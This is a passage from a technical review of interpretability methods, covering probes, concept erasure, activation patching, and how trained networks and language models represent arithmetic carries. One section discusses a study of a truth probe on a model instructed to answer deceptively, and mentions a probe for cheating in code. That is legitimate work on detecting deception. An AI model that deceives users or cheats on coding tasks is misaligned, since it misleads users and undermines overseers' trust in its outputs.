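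The effect of zeroing units also depends on where they are. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), zeroing selected units of the hidden state lowered BLiMP accuracy by almost the same amount as zeroing random ones. Zeroing random units inside the attention and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so an effect specific to selected units would be easier to detect there.

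The closest counterpart to Zhou and colleagues' experiments is *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which studied units that respond differently to two meanings of the same word. In models of up to 345 million parameters, replacing these units' activations with their averages changed the model's predictions 3–5 times as much as doing the same to matched or random groups of units. In models with 12–13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2–2.1, and the absolute changes were tiny. But the damage was specific to the meaning whose units were removed. In GPT-2, removing the units for one meaning raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other.

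Disturbing random units sometimes reproduces an effect as well as disturbing selected ones. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed selected units to imitate the naming errors of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Disturbing random sets of the same size matched the patients' overall error patterns equally well. The resemblance to patients' errors therefore wasn't evidence that the selected units had a special role, although the comparison didn't cover individual patients.

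Single units can also have small effects even when the signal they share has a large one. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model whose feed-forward layer contains explicit logic units. Removing one unit that distinguishes function words from content words barely changed the predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer harmed them 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size.

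Leavitt and Morcos, in their paper on falsifiable research, recommend stating both possibilities before the experiment. For the carry, one prediction is that removing a unit will do damage in proportion to its selectivity on sums where the carry changes the answer. The other is that removing a direction spread over many units will do more damage. To test the first prediction, the random units used for comparison should come from the same layer as the selective units and have similar average activations, because zeroing a very active unit disturbs the next layer more, regardless of what the unit encodes.

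## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe's direction usually involves many units, so a network could depend on it even if removing any single unit barely changes the output. To test whether the network depends on the direction, researchers change the activation along chosen directions while the network runs and check how the output changes. They can project out the probe's direction, erase everything a linear probe could use, or swap in part of the activation from an input with the opposite label.

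### Projecting out one direction

Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. To project it out, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and lets the later layers continue from h′. The probe then gives every input the same score. Researchers often take a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that it uses the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

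Both conclusions assume that the projection removed the variable from the layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked this by training a new probe on the projected activations. He used four-layer networks that tracked one of three things along a sequence: parity, the number of open brackets, or the combined effect of a series of permutations. The networks included transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer recurrent design.

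In a transformer trained on bracket depth, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. In a Mamba network trained on parity, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Bracket depth has 11 possible values, so its probe uses ten directions, and a new probe still worked after all ten were removed.

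### Why a new probe still works

Jiang explains the result with a layer of two units that both hold the label, h = (y, y), where y is 1 for a carry and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probe uses only the first unit, so ŵ = (1, 0). The projection then turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the carry perfectly from the second unit. The network loses the carry if its later layers read only the first unit, but its output stays the same if they read only the second. The layer still holds the carry in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

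This example needs a probe that ignores one of two identical units. A probe with an L2 penalty would weight them equally, and projecting out (1, 1) would remove both copies. In general, the difference between the class averages after the projection is

Δμ − (Δμ·ŵ)ŵ,

which is zero only if the probe points along the mean difference Δμ. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this difference is what matters. If the class averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for any convex loss. If they differ, logistic regression can do better than a constant.

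The most accurate probe's direction can therefore be the wrong one to remove. In the earlier example of two units with correlated noise, the LDA direction (1, 2) was more accurate than the mean difference (1, 0). But after the researcher projects out the LDA direction, a new probe still gets 90.1%, whereas projecting out the mean difference leaves only unit 2, which is uninformative on its own.

### Erasing a subspace

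Iterative nullspace projection removes directions until linear probes fail:

1. Train a linear probe for the label.
2. Project its direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to test what the language model BERT needs to predict words. They erased one grammatical property at a time from the last hidden layer and passed the result to BERT's output layer. Removing many directions is damaging in itself, so for comparison they also tried removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

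| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
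| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing this property did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09. The result for grammatical dependency is weak evidence, because the method removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions and removing dimensions at random was nearly as destructive.

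In this experiment, the input included the words BERT had to predict, so BERT mostly had to repeat them. Elazar and colleagues also ran a version with those words hidden, which is how BERT was trained. Erasing phrase starts then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly to predict hidden words. It may also have used them in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change.

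### Erasing more than the label

Erasure also removes whatever is correlated with the label. Suppose a layer holds two units digits, x and y, in one neuron each, and the network hasn't computed a carry. The mean difference for the carry points along (1, 1), so projecting it out removes x + y and leaves only x − y. If the later layers have no other source for the digits, the network can now get the units digit of the sum right at most 28% of the time, even though it never encoded the carry separately.

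Elazar and colleagues check for this problem by giving the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retraining the output layer. For fine-grained part of speech, word prediction accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so the missing label could explain most of the damage. For grammatical dependency, it recovered only to 73.8%. In the digits example, giving back the carry would raise the best possible accuracy from 28% to only 36%, so the check would detect the problem.

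### Erasing in one step

*LEACE* (short for "least-squares concept erasure") gives a formula that makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, finds the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a yes-or-no label, the formula reduces to

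h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·Δμ)] Δμ,

where μ is the average of all activations and w is the LDA direction. It uses the better probe to decide how much to subtract, but subtracts along the mean difference.

In the example with correlated noise, this turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂). Unit 2 does not change, and unit 1 keeps only the part of its noise that is predictable from unit 2. The average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for projecting out the mean difference.

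A yes-or-no label therefore needs only one subtraction, whereas the iterative method can take dozens of rounds because its probes rarely point along the mean difference. The formula erases the variable from only one layer, and a later layer might rebuild it from other information. To address this, *LEACE* erases the variable at every layer in turn, which it calls concept scrubbing.

A linear score can still be useful when the class averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that its AUROC can be above 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking and not a convex loss. For example, the sum bit in the full adder's raw inputs already has equal class averages, so the formula would change nothing, yet the best plane still gets 75% right. The new probe should therefore be scored on accuracy and AUROC as well as loss.

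### What erasure cost the networks

Jiang used the iterative method and measured the cost as a share of the accuracy that the network had above chance. For parity and permutations, projecting out one direction had cost the small networks between 0 and 4.9%. Erasing the subspace cost 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, compared with at most 3.9% for random subspaces of the same size. (An appendix gives much larger single-direction drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and doesn't explain the difference.)

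He then fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity. Erasure reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and by 0.89 in Mamba-130M. Erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by 0.024 and 0.013, respectively.

These networks output parity, and the erasure took place in or near their last layers, so we already knew that they depend on it. The experiment is therefore a good test of the method, because erasing a subspace revealed this dependence after projecting out one direction had missed it. We learn less from it about how a network uses an intermediate variable such as a carry.

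The erasure was also incomplete. Across both tasks, it reduced probes to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models before reaching the limit of 256 directions. On parity, new probes still averaged 54% for Pythia and 64% for Mamba, and the drop in performance varied widely between fine-tuned copies, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The comparison with random directions is weaker on bracket depth, because 256 directions are a third of the layer and removing random ones lowered Pythia's performance by 0.42. Closed-form erasure might have avoided this, at least for parity, where it removes only one direction.

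After 23 directions were removed from the last layer of one small Mamba network, a new probe for parity reached only 51.4% accuracy, but the network still solved the task. This is odd because normally only a rescaling step and a linear output layer come after the last layer. The rescaling may have made parity linearly readable again, as it did for truth in the toy transformer described earlier, or the new probe may have missed a direction that the output layer used.

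### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Removing a probe's direction might lower the model's accuracy most at the layer where the probe reads the variable best. Jiang projected out the probe's direction at every layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned on bracket depth. The table gives each loss in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above chance, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Most readable layer | Probe accuracy there | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Largest loss |
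|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8% | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The result is clearest for Mamba, where the loss almost disappears over the last four layers while the probe gets more accurate. For the Pythia models, the largest losses have standard deviations of 19 and 23 points across four fine-tuned copies, so it is uncertain exactly which layers they occur at. On parity, probe accuracy and the loss both peaked at the last layer of Pythia-160M. Because the losses come from projecting out single directions, they show where the network is sensitive to the probe's direction but don't establish where it needs the variable.

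### Two checks on the instrument

Jiang recommends checking that the probe and the intervention act on the same vector. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream that entered it. A researcher who saves only the residual stream gets the activation from one block earlier, which differs from the right one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. In Pythia, a standard software option returns the last layer's activation after normalization, while an intervention on that layer changes it before normalization. Neither mistake produces an error message. An earlier analysis with mismatched vectors suggested that the pretrained Mamba had no fragile layer.

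The other check is whether the activations vary along the probe's direction. A researcher who standardizes the units before fitting must divide each weight by that unit's standard deviation to return to the original scale. This gives large weights to units that barely vary, and removing such a direction changes the activations very little. Jiang therefore compares the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions, and disregards single-direction results if the ratio is below three. Most of his probes had ratios in the tens. For the pretrained Mamba on parity the average ratio was 1.0, so the 0.02% loss from removing that direction doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads.

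### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A probe's direction can combine features that the network uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, a truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

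They then split the activation into the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder and ranked the latents in two ways. The probe ranking used |w·dᵢ|, the alignment between the probe's weights w and the latent's direction dᵢ. The model ranking used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in the latent would change that preference. The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common.

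Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips weren't a sign of general breakdown. Ranking latents on half the statements and testing on the other half narrowed the gap, with shared latents flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents flipping 8.5%.

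The title claims more than the experiment shows. Projecting out the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does depend on the direction that the probe found. The probe ranking was the problem, because it ignored how active each latent is. The probe's score is approximately

Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ),

where fᵢ is the latent's activation, so a latent that is rarely active contributes little however well it aligns. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 latents by their actual contribution to the score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. This is close to the point that Haufe and colleagues made about probe weights, which don't show where the signal is.

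The flips may also have occurred simply because the removed latents push every answer towards "True", whether or not the statement is true. The model had answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements, and removing 16 shared latents flipped 86 of those answers but only 4 of the 90 "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control, but removing a general push towards "True" would have the same effect. Setting each latent to its average, instead of removing it, would help distinguish the two explanations. The main experiment also covers only one model and one layer.

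The same method failed on a probe for cheating in computer code because the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Anyone who splits a probe into latents should first check that the reconstruction keeps the probe's signal.

### Swapping in the opposite label

A swap, or activation patching, works on whole activations as well as on single units. For example, in the matched pair 341 + 211 = 552 and 347 + 215 = 562, only the second sum has a carry from the units column. While the network computes the first sum, the researcher replaces its activation at one layer and token with the activation from the same layer and token in the second. If the network uses the carry information in that activation, the tens digit of its answer should change from 5 to 6.

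Jiang swapped the whole residual stream at the answer position in the pretrained Mamba, with one layer still to come. For parity, this moved the model's score for the new answer 97.5% of the way to its usual value. But a whole activation contains many things besides the label. To test a single direction v of length 1, the researcher changes only the component along it:

h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v,

where h* is the activation from the other input. Researchers have used both kinds of swap on models that do arithmetic.

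The direction v can come from a probe or from distributed alignment search, which looks for the v whose swap changes the output most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

### A pathway that is normally dormant

Their example uses a single carry bit c. A layer has three units, h = (c, 0, c), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output equals c, which reaches it through the third unit. The first unit also holds the carry but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is connected but dormant, because it is always 0.

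The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant units. If the researcher swaps the component along v from an input with a carry into one without, the activation changes from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 2 × ½ = 1. Swapping the third unit would change the output by the same amount. The swap along v works because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and moving the activation along v also changes the dormant unit, which affects the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network reads the carry from v.

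Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 when the model has to choose between two names mentioned earlier. The model uses a binary variable, which of the two names came first. They searched for a direction that carries this variable in the hidden units of a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They ran the same search on the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference disappeared, and above 100% it reversed.

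| Swap | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward block. The disconnected part is easy to compute there because the block has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Swapping the whole activation (last row) inserts everything the block would have computed for the other input, yet it slightly strengthened the model's original choice. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked.

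Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect. Random weights contain nothing the model has learned, so finding such a direction isn't evidence that the block encodes the variable.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a fact about how representations spread over several units, and argue that the test for it would also reject genuine directions. In the three-unit network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1) and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the connected part changes the output by 0.2 instead of 1.

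This calculation leaves the connected part shorter than length 1, but the formula for a swap requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the connected part makes the swap change the output by the full 1, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because the network has only one output and the connected parts of both directions rescale to the same vector. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, so the objection holds in a different form. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in their toy example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions trade places.

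The objections to the GPT-2 experiments are more practical. The swap in the feed-forward block flipped only 4.2% of the model's choices, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in preference can also mean little, since a drop in confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about half. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect matters because several components often contribute to the same task, and three effects of this size together would be enough to change the answer.

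Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for factual recall, with a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a search trained and tested on the same pair may only find a way to produce one particular answer. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

A direction that changes the output only when a researcher swaps its value can be useful for controlling the model, but the model doesn't use that direction to pass on the variable when it runs without intervention.

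### Reading the results together

The table applies only if the network's output should depend on the variable for the inputs tested, and if intervening on random directions or subspaces of the same size does much less damage.

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Projection lowers accuracy, but a new probe still works | The network depends on that direction | It could manage with another copy of the variable |
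| Projection changes nothing, and a new probe still works | Nothing about whether the network uses the variable | The network may use another copy |
| Erasure lowers accuracy, and a new probe fails | The network needs the variable or something that goes with it | The erasure may have removed the digits along with the carry |
| Erasure changes nothing, and a new probe fails | The network doesn't need a linear encoding at that layer and token | It may use a nonlinear encoding or another token |
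| Swaps of the direction, of its connected part and of the whole activation all change the output as predicted | The network passes the variable along that direction | The direction may also carry something related |
| The direction swap works, but the whole-activation swap doesn't | The swap probably opened a dormant pathway | The layer may hold two signals that normally cancel |

### Encodings that linear erasure leaves in place

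All these erasure methods aim to defeat linear probes, but the later layers of a network aren't linear. Closed-form erasure of the sum bit from the full adder's raw inputs changes nothing, so the next layer can still compute the sum bit perfectly. A researcher might mistake the unchanged accuracy for evidence that the network doesn't use the sum bit.

A multilayer probe trained after the erasure can detect some of these cases. In Jiang's networks, multilayer probes on the original activations beat linear ones by at most 0.75 points at the relevant layers, which gave little sign of a purely nonlinear encoding. He didn't report the same comparison after erasure, when a nonlinear remnant would matter most. Removing nonlinear information is harder. According to Jiang, a 2022 study by Ravfogel and colleagues extended erasure to one type of nonlinear classifier and found that other types could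 still recover the label.

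## What has been found about carries in trained networks

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and passes an activation, called its state, from each step to the next. If it adds two numbers column by column, starting with the units, earlier columns can affect later digits only through the state. A network that never makes a mistake must therefore be in a different state after a carry than after no carry. Two studies examined how the states differ in such networks.

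### Recurrent networks that add from the right

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on random digit strings 200,000 steps long. At each step, the network received one digit of each number being added and had to output the matching digit of the sum, followed by the final carry at the end of each sum. The researchers penalized large weights and added noise that was strongest for very active units, which pushed the units towards two values, +1 and −1.

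In base 2, three of the 20 recurrent units stayed active after training. One held the carry, one held the carry from the previous step, and one behaved like an exclusive-or. In base 10, ten units stayed active, and only the carry unit had an obvious meaning. In another design, where a separate layer combined the state with the current digits, the recurrent layer needed only two active units in every base tested. This is presumably because the output depends on the carry a column receives, and the next step depends on the carry that column passes on.

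The evidence consists of plots of each unit's activation with and without an incoming carry. In the design with two active units, those units are the network's entire memory, so it must use them. In the base-10 network with ten active units, the nine units besides the carry unit might also contain the carry, so only removing the carry unit would show whether the network depends on it.

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained a network small enough for a proof. They ran an evolutionary search over whole networks, minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the training data with its help. The training data were all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, in binary. The best network has two hidden units. If n and m are the current bits, it computes

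s = n + m + (previous value of the carry unit)

carry unit = s/2, rounded down

output = s − 2 × (carry unit).

s is correct at the first step because there is no previous carry. Whenever s is correct, so are the carry unit and the output, which makes s correct at the next step. The network therefore adds numbers of any length correctly. The best conventional recurrent networks in the comparison reached only 79.4% on new numbers.

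The equations also give the result of any intervention. If we hold the carry unit at zero, the output is n + m, which the researchers cap at 1. The network then outputs a 1 in every position where either number has a 1, so 3 + 3 gives 3. The carry can also be read from the other hidden unit, which holds s.

The search allowed units that round down, which ordinary networks don't have. The proof therefore shows that a single unit can store the carry, but not that ordinary training would produce this solution.

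### A two-layer transformer

A transformer can process all the digits at once, so it doesn't have to pass a carry from step to step. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained six small two-layer transformers on three-digit sums below 1,000. Each digit was one token, and the network output the three digits of the answer at three equals signs. All six learned the task perfectly.

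Kruthoff plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variance and coloured the points by type of sum. In the first layer, columns whose digits add up to 10 or more were separate from the rest, and columns that add up to 9, which produce a carry only if they receive one, formed their own group. After the attention step of the second layer, the points at the answer positions were grouped by whether the digit should receive a carry. The plots don't use a probe fitted to the labels, so the grouping can't be the result of a probe memorizing them.

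He then set parts of the second layer to zero. The table gives the share of answer digits that were still correct, averaged over the six networks.

| Part set to zero | Digits that should receive a carry | Hundreds and tens digits that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Final feed-forward block | 0–14% | 89–99% |
| The more important attention head | 100% | 31–58% |

Without the feed-forward block, nearly all the wrong digits were 1 too low, so the network had added the columns but not the carries. Without the head, the wrong digits were 1 too high. Kruthoff concludes that the head determines where a carry is needed and the block adds it.

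The result for the block is convincing because the damage falls almost entirely on the digits that need a carry and has the predicted size. The result for the head is less clear. Kruthoff describes the networks without the head as unsure, but their accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.38, so some networks may have added an unwanted 1 nearly every time and others almost never.

In one network, about 86 of the 128 feed-forward units were more active on at least one type of carrying sum than on sums without carries. Removing these units stopped every carry and left the other sums correct. Removing the whole block also left most sums without carries correct, so the informative comparison would be with removing 86 random units.

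Kruthoff also looked for the same mechanism in three language models with 7 billion parameters. In Llemma, which was trained for mathematics, removing two attention heads lowered accuracy on four-digit sums from 87% to 30%, and activations at layer 25 formed groups according to whether a carry was needed. He calls this evidence suggestive. He chose the heads by a search that tried other pairs if the first didn't affect accuracy, which exaggerates the effect, and the drop was measured on addition as a whole rather than on carrying.

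### Reading a carry or reading the answer

*Addition in Four Movements* tested LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 97% of its addition problems correctly. The prompts had the form "Calculate: a+b = ", and the linear probes used the activation at the last token, the space after the equals sign. For each of the three columns, the dataset had 1,000 three-digit sums, half of them with a carry, and 80% were used for training. Probe accuracy began to rise steadily around layer 14 and was close to 100% for all three columns by layer 19.

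Probes for the sum also came close to 100% accuracy at layer 19, so the order in which the variables become readable is not evidence that the model computes the carries first. A carry probe could even be reading the sum. The sum alone determines the carry out of the hundreds column, because adding two three-digit numbers produces a carry there exactly when the sum is 1,000 or more. For the units and tens columns, the best rule based on the sum alone is right only about 75% of the time, so the probes for those columns must also use either a carry or the digits of the two numbers.

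A researcher could rule out the answer as a source by holding it fixed. Both 251 + 251 and 247 + 255 make 502, but only the second has a carry from the units column. The paper's data would allow this test, because the sum probes used 400 additions for each of 50 answers. The test still wouldn't rule out the operands, because one operand digit determines the label when the answer is fixed. If the answer ends in 2, for example, there is a carry exactly when the first number ends in 3 or more.

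The 800 training sums include nearly all of the 100 pairs of units digits, so the probe for the units carry could have memorized which pairs produce a carry. Dalton's data split had the same problem.

The paper also describes a later stage, after layer 25, in which the individual digits of the sum become readable. This delay may partly reflect differences in the data. The probes for whole sums only had to distinguish ten neighbouring answers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, and they had 400 examples of each answer. The digit probes covered the whole range of three-digit sums with 1,000 examples in total. The units digit may therefore have been readable by layer 19 in both datasets, but with too few examples for the digit probe to learn it.

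The paper acknowledges that its methods can't show whether the model uses any of these variables, and leaves interventions to future work.

### The correct digit behind a wrong answer

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether the operands could be read from the hidden activations of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model. They recorded activations at the equals sign of three-digit sums below 1,000. At layer 5, small multilayer probes read the six operand digits with 88–100% accuracy. If linear probes can also read them, a linear carry probe would already succeed at layer 5, whether or not the model had added anything.

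Sun and colleagues trained probes for the hundreds digit of the correct sum and the hundreds digit of the model's answer, without labeling carries. The correct digit is the sum of the two hundreds digits plus any carry from the tens. If the model's digit is 1 too low but a probe finds the correct one, the hidden activations contain information about the carry that the output lacks.

The model got only about 1% of sums wrong, but the researchers sampled 800 sums, about half of which it got wrong. In the late layers, logistic, multilayer and circular probes could all read both the model's digit and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. A circular probe projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. A probe that detected only the model's answer would have found the correct digit about half the time. To reach 90% accuracy, the probe for the correct digit must have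 been right on at least 80% of the sums the model got wrong, even if it was right on all the sums the model got right.

Sun and colleagues argue that the probe is not doing the addition itself, because the operands were readable at layer 5 but the correct digit was readable only much later. However, a multilayer probe trained on 560 examples may be unable to learn addition from raw digits. The comparison therefore shows that later layers make the task easier, but not that they contain the finished answer. The researchers conclude something similar, that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

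The sampling suggests a simple way this could happen. Suppose an activation lies almost midway between those for 4 and 5, and the model writes 4. In a sample where half the answers are wrong, such a borderline answer is probably a mistake, so a probe can do well by choosing 5, even without a separate record of the correct answer. On ordinary sums, the same rule would usually be wrong.

The unusual error rate also affects the error detectors that Sun and colleagues trained, most of which were more than 90% accurate. If a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, only about one in twelve of its flags would be correct at the model's normal error rate of 1%.

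Detectors trained on sums presented on their own were about 85% accurate on equations inside worked solutions to word problems. On solutions written in free form, the best detector was 72% accurate.

### The carry potential

*The Shape of Addition* gives an account of what such a close call might be. The paper studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, in which a column can receive a carry of 0, 1 or 2. It proposes that the model first estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ, and then rounds it down to get the carry. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

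Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Φ is the same weighted sum that determines a carry over many columns, divided by a power of ten.

If a layer encodes Φ, labelling each sum with its carry divides a continuous range at the whole numbers. A sum with Φ = 1.02 gets the same label as one with Φ = 1.98, even though its activation is much closer to that of a sum with Φ = 0.98, which has a different label. A probe can still score well because few sums lie close to a whole number, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the layer encodes a discrete carry or a continuous potential. A researcher can test this by checking whether the probe's output rises with Φ among sums with a carry of 1. If the layer does encode Φ, a label such as "the carry is exactly 1" is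 also harder to read, because it covers a middle range of Φ that no single threshold can isolate.

The main analysis used the final layer at the token before the fifth digit of the answer, with equal numbers of each carry.

| Variable | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column's own sum | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
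| Φ, estimated by regression and rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

A probe could compute the carry from the correct digit and the column's sum, so these scores don't show that the layer encodes the carry separately. The answer digit to the left, which the model has already written, also gives information about the incoming carry when the column's digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens in 20% of random columns.

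The evidence for a continuous quantity comes mostly from elsewhere. Among activations with the same column sum, distance from the average activation for a given carry increased with the difference in Φ. The model's errors were also concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number. The paper fits these errors by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to Φ before rounding. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of an error is

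Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For sums of three numbers, the best fit was σ = 0.05. The predicted error rate is then 50% at a whole number, 21% at Φ = 1.96 and practically zero at Φ = 1.51. For five numbers σ rose to 0.25, which gives an error rate of about 5% even at 1.51.

This pattern fits the theory, but it could also occur without noise. A model that used only the next one or two columns would also make its mistakes near whole numbers, because more distant columns determine the carry there. Among sums with the same Φ, limited lookahead predicts that the error rate depends on which column determines the carry, while the noise model predicts that it does not.

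The paper also reports an intervention on the final layer, which moved individual activations along the direction from the average activation for "digit 4, carry 1" to the average for "digit 5, carry 2". For two correctly answered sums, with Φ = 1.62 and 2.36, the output digit changed after a shift of about 0.5. For two wrongly answered sums, with Φ = 1.96 and 2.00, it changed after shifts of only 0.1 and 0.3.

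The paper interprets this as evidence that a carry-like direction controls the model's answer. But the two averages differ in the output digit as well as the carry, and after the final layer the model only has to convert the activation into a token. Moving the activation towards the average for 5 would make the model write 5 even if the layer did not encode the carry. A small shift would also change any answer that scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. The intervention would be more informative in an earlier layer.

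Another experiment recomputed digits from the probes' readings of the column sum and Φ whenever these were inconsistent with the model's answer, which raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, accuracy was 96.0% with the true carry and the probe's column sum, but 90.5% with the true column sum and the probe's carry, so the carry reading was the less reliable of the two.

### Carries on a ring

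In multiplication, carries can be much larger. In 47 × 85, the units column gives 7 × 5 = 35, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 3. The tens column gives 4 × 5 + 7 × 8 = 76, which plus the carry of 3 is 79, so the digit is 9 and the carry is 7.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small six-block transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Carries in their data went up to 30. With a space between digits, the best of three networks got 89% of products entirely right, while a single network trained without spaces got 1%. The network predicts each answer digit at the space token before it, so they looked for the carry there.

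Block and column numbers start at 0, with columns counted from the right. For each column, the activations at the space formed a ring in the directions of greatest variance. After block 3, the points for column 3, the thousands digit, lay around the ring in order of the carry they received. Products without carries occupied only a short arc, and products with carries in all seven possible columns nearly closed the ring. After block 5, the last block, the points grouped by output digit instead.

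Which labels are linearly separable depends on whether the carry values lie on a ring or a straight line. A line across the ring can cut off any run of neighbouring values, so it can separate "the carry is 15 or more" and also "the carry is exactly 12", which is not separable on a straight scale such as Φ. No line in the ring's plane separates odd carries from even ones, because they alternate around the ring. Regression on one direction also predicts the carry's value badly, because no direction orders the carries from smallest to largest. Sun and colleagues found this with digits, which also form a circle in Gemma's late layers. Their linear regression failed, although logistic regression succeeded.

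Values on a ring can be linearly separable with only a tiny margin. If the carries from 0 to 30 were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the best line between the lower and upper halves would have a margin of about 0.10. A line that isolates one value would have a margin of about 0.01, so a little noise could hide the separation.

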